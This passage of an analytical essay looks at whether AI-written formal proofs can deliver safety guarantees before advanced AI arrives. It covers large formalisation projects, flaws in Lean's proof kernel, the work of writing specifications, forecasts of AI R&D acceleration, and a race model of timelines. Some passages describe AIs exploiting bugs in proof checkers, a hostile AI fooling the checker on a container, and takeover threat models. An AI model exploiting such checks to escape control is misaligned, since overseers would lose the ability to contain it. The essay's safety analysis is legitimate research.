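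To test the HACMS helicopter, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gave hackers six weeks and access to part of the helicopter's computer network, but they never reached the flight controls. Most of the onboard software was unverified, but seL4 isolated it from the controls, so a fairly small proof protected a much larger system.

### Eleven days for Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995 that relied on a great deal of earlier mathematics. In 2024, mathematicians began to formalise the proof, rewriting it in enough detail for a computer to check every step. They expected this to take years.

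Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents formalized a proof of the theorem in 11 days in August 2026. They wrote 13 million lines in Lean, a programming language for proofs. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, occasionally told them what to work on next, but according to Anthropic, people wrote no mathematics except the one-line statement of the theorem. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded once they had a shared map of which theorems depended on which.

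In October, the company Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 100 mathematicians had written the original proof, in more than 500 articles. Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents, which wrote 43.1 million lines in 24 days. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports 34 noteworthy places where the published argument needed repair. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, describes a different route around the most serious one. Nine days later, Axiom released *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, which covers a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry.

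The seL4 team produced about 10,000 lines of proof per person-year. At that pace, the Fermat proof would have taken 1,300 person-years. If an AI writes ten lines where a careful person would write one, the estimate falls to 130 person-years, which is still very long compared with 11 days.

Smaller projects no longer need a company's resources. In *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, Traytel (2026) describes formalising the main theorem of a cousin's new paper in financial mathematics, a subject he says he is clueless about. It took three weeks, a personal Claude subscription and a lot of encouragement. Not long before, when Claude Code was new, an engineer reported in Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* that Claude Code could do many difficult steps of a proof but needed an expert to manage the project.

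### From theorems to software

Proving software correct seemed harder. One standard method uses a program to turn code and its specification into a list of statements to prove. According to a June 2026 talk (Lean, 2026), this method had "not scaled so far" with tools like Lean.

Four months later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from a Google project that tests software by feeding it huge numbers of inputs, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). The researchers turned these tests, which check some inputs for memory errors, into theorems that rule out such errors for every input up to 64 megabytes. There are more than 10 to the power of 160 million such inputs, too many to test. Claude also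 found hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction.

In November, Google DeepMind went beyond memory errors. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved that code from the messaging app Signal has important security properties. One is that someone who steals today's keys can't use them to read earlier messages. The proof covers the compiled code that a processor runs, so it doesn't rely on the compiler to translate the program correctly. But it applies to a small program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole Signal library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

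The DafnyBench benchmark tests whether an AI can add the hints that an automatic checker needs to verify an existing program. The best score rose from 68% to 96% in about a year, ending in 2025. Writing a new program and its proof from a formal specification was harder. In September 2025, researchers including Max Tegmark reported success rates of 82% in Dafny, a language whose checker fills in many proof steps by itself, but only 27% in Lean.

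*VeriBench* (2026) is more demanding. According to *Can we secure AI with formal methods*, its 113 tasks include simple exercises, classic algorithms and security problems. For each one, the AI gets a short Python program or a description and has to write a Lean version, tests, theorems that define what counts as correct, and proofs of those theorems. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote Lean code that even compiled for only about one task in eight.

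These scores are now old. A newer leaderboard from Lean has formal mathematics problems meant to be mostly beyond the public models of the time. Lean now credits the top system, Axiom's, with 264 solutions. Benchmark problems are also small and neatly stated, so the 123 libraries are better evidence of what AI can do with real software.

### Why the author of a proof doesn't matter

In Lean, a small trusted program called the kernel checks proofs. It should reject any invalid proof, so nobody has to understand the 13 million lines or trust whoever wrote them.

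Checking a proof is easier than finding one, but it can still take a lot of computing power. Kevin Buzzard, who started the human effort to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, recalls in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that his own computer ran out of memory when checking Claude's proof. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026, someone published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem. Openwall (2026) reports that both the kernel and Nanoda, an independently written checker, accepted it. Three days later, a researcher traced the false proof to a bug in the kernel. According to Lean's release notes (2026), Nanoda didn't have this bug but had a different one, and a single proof could exploit both. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, expects this to keep happening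 because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

Other false proofs are easier to catch. In September, the security company Trail of Bits published a tiny fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that exploited a fault in how Lean extracts part of a text. If someone asked for one character from far beyond the end of a text, Lean's definition gave an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole text. This mismatch made it possible to "prove" that an empty text is not empty, and anything follows from a contradiction. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that the trick requires an extra axiom that the compiler can be trusted. Lean lists the axioms that each proof uses, and Claude's proof uses only the three standard ones.

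Lean's *Comparator* tool checks proofs from untrusted authors and can run Nanoda as a second checker. For Claude's proof, a comparator also confirmed that the theorem was the intended one. But the July bug could get past Comparator too.

A false proof that lasts three days is mostly an embarrassment for mathematicians, but it could be a disaster for a container that holds a hostile AI, because the AI needs to fool the checker only once. Adding checkers helps only if at least one of them has no bug that the AI can find. Still, a checker's kernel is small, and anyone can attack it in advance. Lean's September release fixed three more faults that AI had found in deliberate attacks. People can therefore use ordinary engineering to work on making the checker trustworthy.

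### Deciding what to prove

A proof checker can't tell whether a formal statement means what people think it means. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a statement, though nobody could prove it. A statement that is true but not the one intended is more dangerous, because its proof can pass the checker.

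In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader could easily have assumed it did.

The amount that people have to check varies enormously:

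| Proof | Lines of proof | Lines people have to trust | Lines of proof per trusted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fermat's Last Theorem** | 13 million | 1, plus standard definitions | 13 million |
| **Finite simple groups** | 43.1 million | About 5,600 | About 7,700 |
| **Signal's messaging code** | 6.5 million | About 26,000 | 250 |

Fermat's theorem is about whole numbers, which mathematicians defined long ago. The classification needs definitions of many unusual groups, and in November Buzzard had not yet met anyone who had carefully checked them. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom managed to prove it. The Signal proof needs a description of what the processor does and of what it means for messages to be secure. Three projects are too few to establish a trend, but in general a theorem about the physical or social world needs more description than a theorem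 about numbers.

*Verified but Vacuous* (2026) distinguishes ways AI-written "verified" code can fail. The checker may reject the proof, or it may accept a proof of a theorem that has no connection to the specification. Even a connected theorem may be useless if the specification defines "correct" as a condition that every number meets. A simple program can detect a missing connection, but not whether the specification captures what people wanted.

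Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that the bottleneck has moved from proof to specification and modelling. They work for a company that sells help with these tasks, but independent evidence supports them. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, examines a bug in a cryptographic system whose developers had announced that all its core components were verified. The proofs established strong properties of certain parts, but less than many readers would have assumed from the announcement. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about formal verification but gets little confidence from the bare claim that a system is verified, because people mean so many different things by it.

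The bottleneck is much less severe where someone has already written down what counts as correct. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool that takes a program in one proof language and automatically writes the theorem that a correct Lean translation must satisfy. AI then produced verified translations of 97% of the 1,276 statements in a textbook. The 123 libraries also came with tests that Anthropic could turn into specifications. There is no existing program or set of tests from which to derive a specification for "this AI will not help anyone seize power".

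AI can also draft specifications, and the agents on the Fermat project checked one another's intermediate statements. That was safe because a mistake in those statements could only have made the final proof fail. But if the definition of harm were wrong, a proof could be valid and still prove the wrong thing. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that even in mathematics, a badly run rush to formalise everything would probably do lasting damage.

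### Large neural networks

Proofs about neural networks have advanced much less than proofs about ordinary programs. In an annual competition called VNN-COMP, researchers test tools for proving, for example, that no tiny change to the pixels of a given picture would make a network classify it differently. The tools usually have minutes per question. Most of the networks are small, but one in 2022 had 138 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Leading language models are thought to have hundreds of billions or more. Such a proof also covers only one picture and tiny changes to it, so it doesn't show that a car's camera will recognise pedestrians.

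The difficulty arises because the tools cannot check every input, so they calculate a range of possible outputs for each artificial neuron instead. Suppose that two neurons always output the same number, between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one output from the other. The true result is always 0, but a tool that uses only the two ranges can narrow it only to between −1 and 1. If each layer of a network doubles such errors, 50 layers multiply them by about 10¹⁵, and the final range is too wide to be useful. Better tools track some of the relationships between neurons' outputs, but this takes much more computation.

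Understanding how a network works could make the proofs shorter. Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who later helped verify the 123 libraries, tested this with colleagues in 2024. They trained very simple one-layer networks to pick the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 17 million possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. Proofs that used an explanation of the network were much shorter, but they tended to guarantee lower accuracy, because small details the explanation left out added up. A language model that reads 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁷⁰⁰ possible inputs, which is too many to try, so a proof would need an extremely good explanation of the model.

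AI that writes millions of lines of proof a day will probably raise these limits. But it can't find a short proof if none exists, and nobody designed large networks to have one. Researchers would still have to define dangerous behaviour in terms of the numbers inside the network.

### Where cheap proof helps most

Suppose a project would take ten years by hand, and AI makes the proofs a thousand times faster. If the proofs would have taken nine of those years, the project now takes just over one year. If they would have taken only two, it still takes just over eight. Cheap proof therefore helps most where people already know what they want and have a good model of the system:

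| Target | How much cheap proof helps | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|
| **Software** | A great deal | State what the program should do, and get people to use the verified version |
| **Hardware** | A great deal for designs, but little for finished chips | Check that the factory followed the design and nobody tampered with the result |
| **Power grids** | A fair amount, mostly for the software and controllers | Measure the equipment, and model demand, weather and staff |
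| **A frontier model's behaviour** | Little for the model itself, more for the container around it | Define harmful behaviour, and find a structure that makes proof possible |
| **A society's outcome** | Almost none directly | Agree on what counts as a good outcome, and predict what people will do |

Even for software, cost is not the only obstacle to proof. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience* points out that old languages such as COBOL, which is still common, may lack a precise mathematical account of what their programs mean. Someone would have to write one before proving anything about those programs. AI could do much of that work, since people can check the account against what COBOL programs do when they run.

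Engineers can test a model of a power grid's transformer in the same way, but they can't rerun last winter to test a model of how ten thousand customers use electricity. They can allow for a wide range of demand, but this weakens the guarantee. The staff are harder to allow for. If a tired operator might override the controller, engineers have to assume in the proof that this never happens, design the system to prevent it, or prove that the guarantee holds whatever the operator does.

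The HACMS helicopter is the most useful precedent for a frontier model. Engineers proved that the camera's software couldn't reach the controls, without having to prove that the software itself was safe. Easier proof makes it much more realistic to build a similar container or gatekeeper around an AI. But most of a frontier model's value comes from interacting with people, which the helicopter's camera didn't have to do.

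Guaranteeing anything about a society is harder still, because its members respond to the guarantee. If a government announces that AI systems with a certain proof are safe, companies will use them in more places, including some that the proof doesn't cover. Predicting this takes evidence about how companies and governments behave, which accumulates over years, and running more AI agents can't speed it up.

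## How much time is left, and whether AI help closes the gap

AI that can prove theorems in days can also help companies build more capable AI, so it may shorten both the time needed to find a guarantee and the time left to find it. Outsiders could long do little more than guess how much AI was speeding up the leading developers. In November 2026, METR published an estimate based on unusual access to one of them, and several forecasters soon moved their predicted dates earlier.

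### Acceleration at Anthropic

A small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

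The main published evidence is an index that combines the results of many tests. The scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers.

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

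Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. METR took no payment from Anthropic, which makes its judgment more credible, but the 80% figure is still a guess based on data few people have seen.

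Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Models improve through more computing power and better algorithms. If each used to contribute half of the progress, and only the algorithms now improve faster, they have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. If experiments and researchers' work matter equally, tripling the rate of new algorithms takes about nine times as much work. Sustaining that pace takes even more, because the easiest ideas run out sooner. Cotra estimates, with great uncertainty, that AI now speeds up Anthropic's researchers by a factor of 10, and staff there informally report a factor of about 12.

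Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. As Cotra describes it, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. On 9 November, Anthropic published its judgment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, in a filing quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), it announced that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the research is heading. For some purposes, the 10 November announcement may have come late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that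 models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, although it agrees that they carried little risk of catastrophe.

### Where the forecasts stand

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published new forecasts five days after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, meaning roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. They all now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, gave it even odds of happening before 2029.

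In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also reports a warning from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

Toby Ord, of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, expects a much longer wait. *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) gives his median date as 2038 for AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if misaligned, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. Ord also cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median date for the full automation of remote work was 2045.

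| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| **Lifland and colleagues** | AI can replace a company's AI researchers | Probably in 2027 |
| **Lifland and colleagues** | AI surpasses top experts at virtually every task | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| **Mowshowitz** | AI can replace a company's AI researchers | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| **Ord** | AI could take over the world, and doubles the rate of progress | Median of 2038 |

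Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of event. Ord calls his event the deadline for alignment, so it is the closest match to the deadline for a guarantee. An AI that can replace AI researchers might not be able to take over the world, but its owner could use it to build one that can. The real deadline might therefore come within months of the first event in the table, or years after it if further progress is hard.

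Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027, and extending staff reports of their own speed gives mid-2028. The group's full model, limited to runs that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. Most of these methods use recent data from a single company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

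The model had also just made a large error. In August, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 in November, the figure the group infers from METR's report. Earlier in the year, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). A forecast that changes this much in response to a few months of data could move back if progress slows.

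### Who has been right so far

Forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress far more often than they have overestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the public. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders expected slightly too much. A forecaster would have done well by assuming that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen months.

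Todd's own forecasts were also too slow. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. The largest error was about open problems. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven famous questions in mathematics) was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

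This record gives good reason to take early deadlines seriously, but it doesn't show that the earliest forecasts are right. Many of the misses had the same cause, since nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. They are therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent mistakes would be. Most forecasters also correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now. Even the *AI 2027* scenario, one of the most accurate forecasts, was slightly too fast, with events moving at 70–90% of its pace.

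Ord instead concludes that planners should spread their expectations over a wide range of dates, because well-informed people have disagreed for years and most of them are individually very unsure. In March, for example, Kokotajlo thought AI as good as top experts at virtually everything was most likely to arrive in 2028, but he put the median at 2030 and gave a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years.

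In a July interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord said that AI improving itself probably wouldn't set off an intelligence explosion, though he considered one credible and couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months. He thinks whether one happens depends partly on what kind of work progress requires. If small changes and repeated testing are enough, today's models may be able to do the work, and growth could be explosive. If progress needs rare creative ideas, such as building AI from networks of simple units, the models haven't yet shown they can produce them.

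AI's mathematical results since July count somewhat against Ord, because some people had doubted that AI could solve such hard problems. But these were famous open problems that people had already posed, and Ord doubts whether AI can invent new theories and choose the right questions. METR's evidence doesn't settle this either, since much of it comes from tasks with clear answers.

Ord also compares a newly trained superintelligence to a brilliant graduate, who would still need between six months and 20 years of experience to do a senior job well. This is a good reason to expect a delay before AI transforms the economy, but a weaker reason to expect a late deadline for safety work. An AI doesn't need to be able to run a company like Apple before it can design a more dangerous AI.

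Both of Ord's forecasts predate METR's report, so their dates should probably be somewhat earlier. But a year of test scores from one company can't rule out a deadline in the late 2030s.

### A race between two clocks

A simple model can turn these dates into odds. Suppose the guarantee is equally likely to arrive in any given month, however long researchers have already worked on it, and the same is true of the deadline. Waits like these follow what mathematicians call an exponential distribution. If the guarantee takes *g* years on average, the deadline takes *d* years on average, and the two are independent, then:

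chance that the guarantee comes first = *d* / (*d* + *g*)

In any short period, the chance that the guarantee arrives is proportional to 1/*g*, and the chance that the deadline arrives is proportional to 1/*d*. The chance that the guarantee arrives first is therefore 1/*g* divided by (1/*g* + 1/*d*), which simplifies to the formula above.

These inputs are only illustrative. For the guarantee, 5 and 10 years are the ends of Dalrymple's original range, and 45 is the middle of Leahy's. For the deadline, 5 years is a round number between the early and late forecasts. Forecasters usually give medians, which in this model are about 69% of the average wait. A median of one year therefore means an average of 1.44 years, and Ord's median of 12 years means an average of 17.3.

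| Average wait for the deadline | Guarantee takes 5 years | Guarantee takes 10 years | Guarantee takes 45 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1.44 years** (median of one year) | 22% | 13% | 3% |
| **5 years** | 50% | 33% | 10% |
| **15 years** (after a halt) | 75% | 60% | 25% |
| **17.3 years** (Ord's median) | 78% | 63% | 28% |

With a ten-year guarantee, someone who gives equal weight to the first and last rows should put the chance of success at 38%. Averaging the two waits before applying the formula would give 48%, which is too high because the extra years in the slow case don't help if the fast case happens.

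A halt helps a great deal in this model. If it raises the average wait for the deadline from 5 years to 15, a guarantee that takes ten years on average to develop has a 60% chance of arriving in time, up from about 33%. A halt that reliably prevents dangerous systems for ten years, and then leaves an average wait of 5, also makes the average 15. But it raises the chance to 75%, because the deadline cannot fall within the first ten years.

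The model leaves out several things that would lower the odds:

- **Research happens in stages.** A guarantee that needs ten years of work can't arrive next month. If it took exactly ten years, and the average wait for the deadline were 5, the chance would be 14% instead of 33%.
- **Developers need time to adopt the result.** One year of adoption would cut the 33% to 27%.
- **A guarantee may be impossible.** Someone who gives even odds that it is possible should halve every figure in the table.

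It also leaves out partial guarantees, which could protect particular systems before a full guarantee is ready. Progress toward the singularity and progress toward a guarantee aren't really independent, since the same AI speeds up both.

### When both clocks run faster

Suppose AI doubles the speed of all research. In the example where the average wait is 5 years for the deadline and 10 years for the guarantee, the waits fall to 2.5 and 5 years. The chance that the guarantee comes first is still one in three, because both waits shrink by the same factor.

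It does make things worse for anyone who can't speed up. If companies and governments still need a year to adopt the guarantee, the chance falls from 27% to 22%, because that year now takes up more of the available time.

If AI makes safety research *a* times as fast and capability research *c* times as fast, the formula becomes:

chance that the guarantee comes first = *d* / (*d* + *g* × *c*/*a*)

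Only the ratio of *c* to *a* matters. If capability research becomes twice as fast and work on the guarantee becomes six times as fast, the chance rises from 33% to 60%, the same as with the halt that triples the average wait. If capability research becomes twice as fast and work on the guarantee does not speed up, the chance falls to 20%.

AI that speeds up proofs could raise or lower the chance of finishing in time. Suppose it makes proofs a thousand times faster but also doubles the speed of capability research. Compared with no AI help for either, the chance rises to 71% if proofs were nine years of a ten-year project, but falls to 24% if they were only two.

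Current forecasts can mislead if AI's help is counted on only one side. Lifland and colleagues already include AI's help with capability research, but Dalrymple's estimate of 5 to 10 years dates from 2022, before AI could write millions of lines of proof, so it may be too long for the parts that AI can now do.

### Which research AI speeds up more

The safety tax is the extra effort developers must put into safety to avoid disaster. Cotton-Barratt (2024) argues in *AI safety tax dynamics* that this tax depends on what AI automates first. Developers have to invest more in safety to keep up if AI gets good at capability research before safety research, and can invest less if the order is reversed.

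Cotton-Barratt suspects that capability research will be easier to automate early than safety research. It has better measures of success, so an AI can try thousands of training methods and keep those that raise a model's test scores. Good safety research may also require a kind of philosophical competence to recognise which directions are safer, and capability research seems less likely to need this.

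The first argument doesn't apply to proofs, because a proof checker's result for each attempt is at least as clear as a test score. An AI that searches for danger scores or verifies a container's software can therefore work at full speed. This is the best reason to think AI might help more with guarantees than with other safety research, and perhaps more than with capability research, which also has to wait for expensive training runs.

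The argument about philosophical competence is harder to answer, because someone must still decide what to prove. Will Aldred, commenting on Cotton-Barratt's essay, pointed out that OpenAI's o1 model had improved most in subjects with clear right and wrong answers and much less in others, such as personal writing. He gave only a 30–40% chance that superintelligence would be philosophically competent by default, even if it was trying to do what its users wanted.

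Cotton-Barratt replied that safety research may need only a weaker form of competence. The question of whether people would later regard an AI's actions as terrible has a factual answer, even though nobody can safely run the experiment to find it. Developers could train AI to reason about such questions by giving it small artificial problems whose answers they already know. This might work, but an AI that reasons well about these problems may not reason well about the real world, where nobody could check its answers.

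An AI's motives are a worry as well as its errors. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, breaks the danger of AI takeover into two claims: AI agents might become powerful enough to disempower humanity, and they might be motivated to do it. Developers can therefore work on an AI's motives, or limit and monitor what it can do. A proof checker is one such limit, so the motives of an AI that only writes proofs matter much less. But if the AI also recommends a definition of harm, people have to judge the recommendation themselves or trust the AI's motives.

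People may therefore need a trustworthy AI before AI can help with the conceptual work of making AI trustworthy. They can partly avoid this problem by using weaker models that they have studied for longer, or by asking AI to find faults in definitions that people wrote. A fault is often easy to confirm once it has been pointed out. But both methods are slower than letting the most capable model do everything, and a company in a race might not accept the delay. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave humanity in an extremely bad position.

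People can also partly choose how fast each kind of research goes. Cotton-Barratt expects strong superintelligence to be good at every kind of research, so that progress in each field will depend mainly on how much computing power people give that field. By then, much of the theory needed to make AI safe may also exist. He therefore expects the greatest danger earlier, when AI is mildly or moderately superintelligent and may have advanced much further in some fields than in others. A guarantee would have to be ready for that period, which could come before AI is any good at deciding what the guarantee should cover.

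## What an extra year of work on guarantees is worth

People are already working on guarantees, so a researcher or funder needs to know the marginal value of this work, which is the difference that one more unit of it makes. Suppose ten people on a project will remove four percentage points of risk, and an eleventh would raise this to 4.1. The first ten remove an average of 0.4 points each, but the eleventh adds only 0.1. Another person may therefore add little to a good project, and a project that will probably fail can still be a good choice if hardly anyone is working on it.

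### Having an answer sooner

If one person doesn't make a discovery, someone else usually makes it later. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom therefore treated a discovery as worth only what people gain by having the information earlier. According to *Superintelligence 29*, a reading group's summary of the book's last chapter, many questions in mathematics and philosophy can be left until later, when people or machines will be better equipped to answer them. Questions about AI safety are different because the answers may come too late.

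Suppose extra work would let researchers finish a guarantee in nine years instead of ten. The extra work matters only if the deadline falls in the tenth year, because the guarantee would be too late for any earlier deadline and in time for any later one regardless. If the average wait for the deadline is five years, and it is equally likely to arrive in any month if it hasn't already, the chance of this is about 3%. The chance is 12% for a guarantee that would take two years instead of three, and only 0.4% for one that would take 19 instead of 20. So if the deadline is probably near, a year's progress is worth much more to a project that is nearly finished than to one that is far from done.

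The £18 million strand that ARIA cancelled is a good example of Bostrom's point, because it would have given only a short head start on the AI companies. Similarly, if AI will be able to write a proof cheaply next year, writing it by hand now gains one year's use of it. That year could be worth a lot if the proof protects a hospital, but almost nothing if the proof can't be used until a specification is ready in five years.

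### Reasons to wait and reasons to start

In a 2014 essay on when to work on existential risk, Ord gave people's nearsightedness about the future as the main reason to wait. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may later find that another danger was more urgent, that new policies would have helped more, or that ordinary AI research would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought specific research done early might easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

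MIRI's experience supports this. Its researchers spent years on the theory of an AI that proves things about its own code, but companies then built advanced AI by training large networks on human writing.

But some kinds of work are worth more when people do them early:

- **Changing course.** The sooner a field stops heading in the wrong direction, the less work it wastes.
- **Gaining skills.** A researcher who trains early has more years in which to use the training.
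- **Growth.** Ord thought that an hour spent recruiting people could lead to a hundred extra hours of work later, though a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

He thought early work on growth or a better direction might be worth ten times as much as other work. Nearsightedness also matters less for money, influence and general skills, because people can still use them if the problem turns out to be different from what they expected.

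Ord's figures assumed plenty of time. Expert surveys from that period suggested that human-level AI was 25 to 35 years away. A movement that grows by 20% a year will be 95 times as large after 25 years. It will be nine times as large after 12 years, which is how far away Ord's median date was in 2026, and only 1.4 times as large after two years. Recruiting students therefore makes little sense for someone who expects the deadline in 2028.

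Another reason to start early is that some work has to happen in order. Builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before they have built the ninth, however many builders there are. Ord was least sure about this reason, because examples from business suggested that projects needed a head start of at most a couple of years.

An extra year may matter more for guarantees. Suppose people need two years to agree on what counts as harm, then two years to build and audit a world model, and then one year to adopt the result. The guarantee will take at least five years, even if AI can write all the proofs in a day. Starting on the definition of harm a year earlier would bring the guarantee forward by a year, whereas starting on the proofs a year earlier would make no difference. But researchers are also most likely to aim at the wrong problem when they write the definition, because they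 have to write it before they have seen the systems it will cover.

### Preparing for an early deadline

After writing the essay, Ord added a note about a strong argument for early research that he had missed. The argument, from Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), starts from the idea that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of total effort adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. One more researcher then makes ten times as much difference in a field of 100 people as in a field of 1,000. If the deadline comes early, fewer people will have worked on the problem, so each of them will have mattered more. Also, only people working today can prepare for an early deadline, while others will have time to prepare for a late one.

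Cotton-Barratt compared work for AI that arrives within 20 years with work for AI that arrives 20 to 70 years from now. In a simple model, the value of the early work relative to the late work is the product of three ratios. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute guessed each one, and the medians were:

- 0.22 for how likely early AI was, compared with late AI
- 1.5 for how well people could aim their work at early AI, compared with late AI
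- 10 for how much work the problem would receive in total if AI came late, compared with if it came early.

The product is 3.3, so work for early AI was about three times as valuable as work for late AI, even though early AI seemed much less likely. But a second model counted only how work today attracts more work later. It gave 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which made work for late AI about 1.5 times as valuable as work for early AI. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth was somewhere in between, and tentatively concluded that people should give more attention to early AI.

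The guesses varied widely. For the total amount of work, one researcher guessed a ratio of 1.4 and another guessed 30. With the other two medians unchanged, these guesses would make work for early AI worth between half and ten times as much as work for late AI.

The first ratio is now out of date. If early and late AI are equally likely, the two models give 15 and 3, and both results favour preparing for early AI. The other guesses are also more than ten years old, so these exact figures don't mean much, but recent forecasts have strengthened the case for preparing for early AI.

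Cotton-Barratt's argument supports the parts of the work on guarantees that researchers could finish soon, such as a more trustworthy proof checker or a better container, because a guarantee that takes ten years is no use if AI becomes dangerous in two. It gives much less support to building a complete model of the physical world.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, questions whether people should concentrate on early deadlines. It compares futures in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. With more time, people working on AI safety could raise more money, train more researchers and understand the problem better. Forethought also estimates that if humanity avoids an AI takeover, its future will be 30–50% more valuable in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, mainly because very early AI makes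 it easier for a few people to seize power. Preventing one percentage point of takeover risk in 2035 could then be worth as much as preventing 1.5 points in 2027.

Forethought concludes that researchers who can start immediately should probably prepare for AI that is only a few years away, because there would be no time to train others. It concludes that funders should look closer to ten years ahead, because spending large sums well takes time and they might later be able to hire huge numbers of AI systems to do research. Funders who want proofs can already pay AI to write them, so they have less reason to save their money.

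These comparisons leave out how likely each date is. Forethought published the note in January 2026, ten months before METR's report on Anthropic made an early date look more likely. The report therefore makes preparing for 2027 more attractive than it looks from the note alone.

### Spending now or saving

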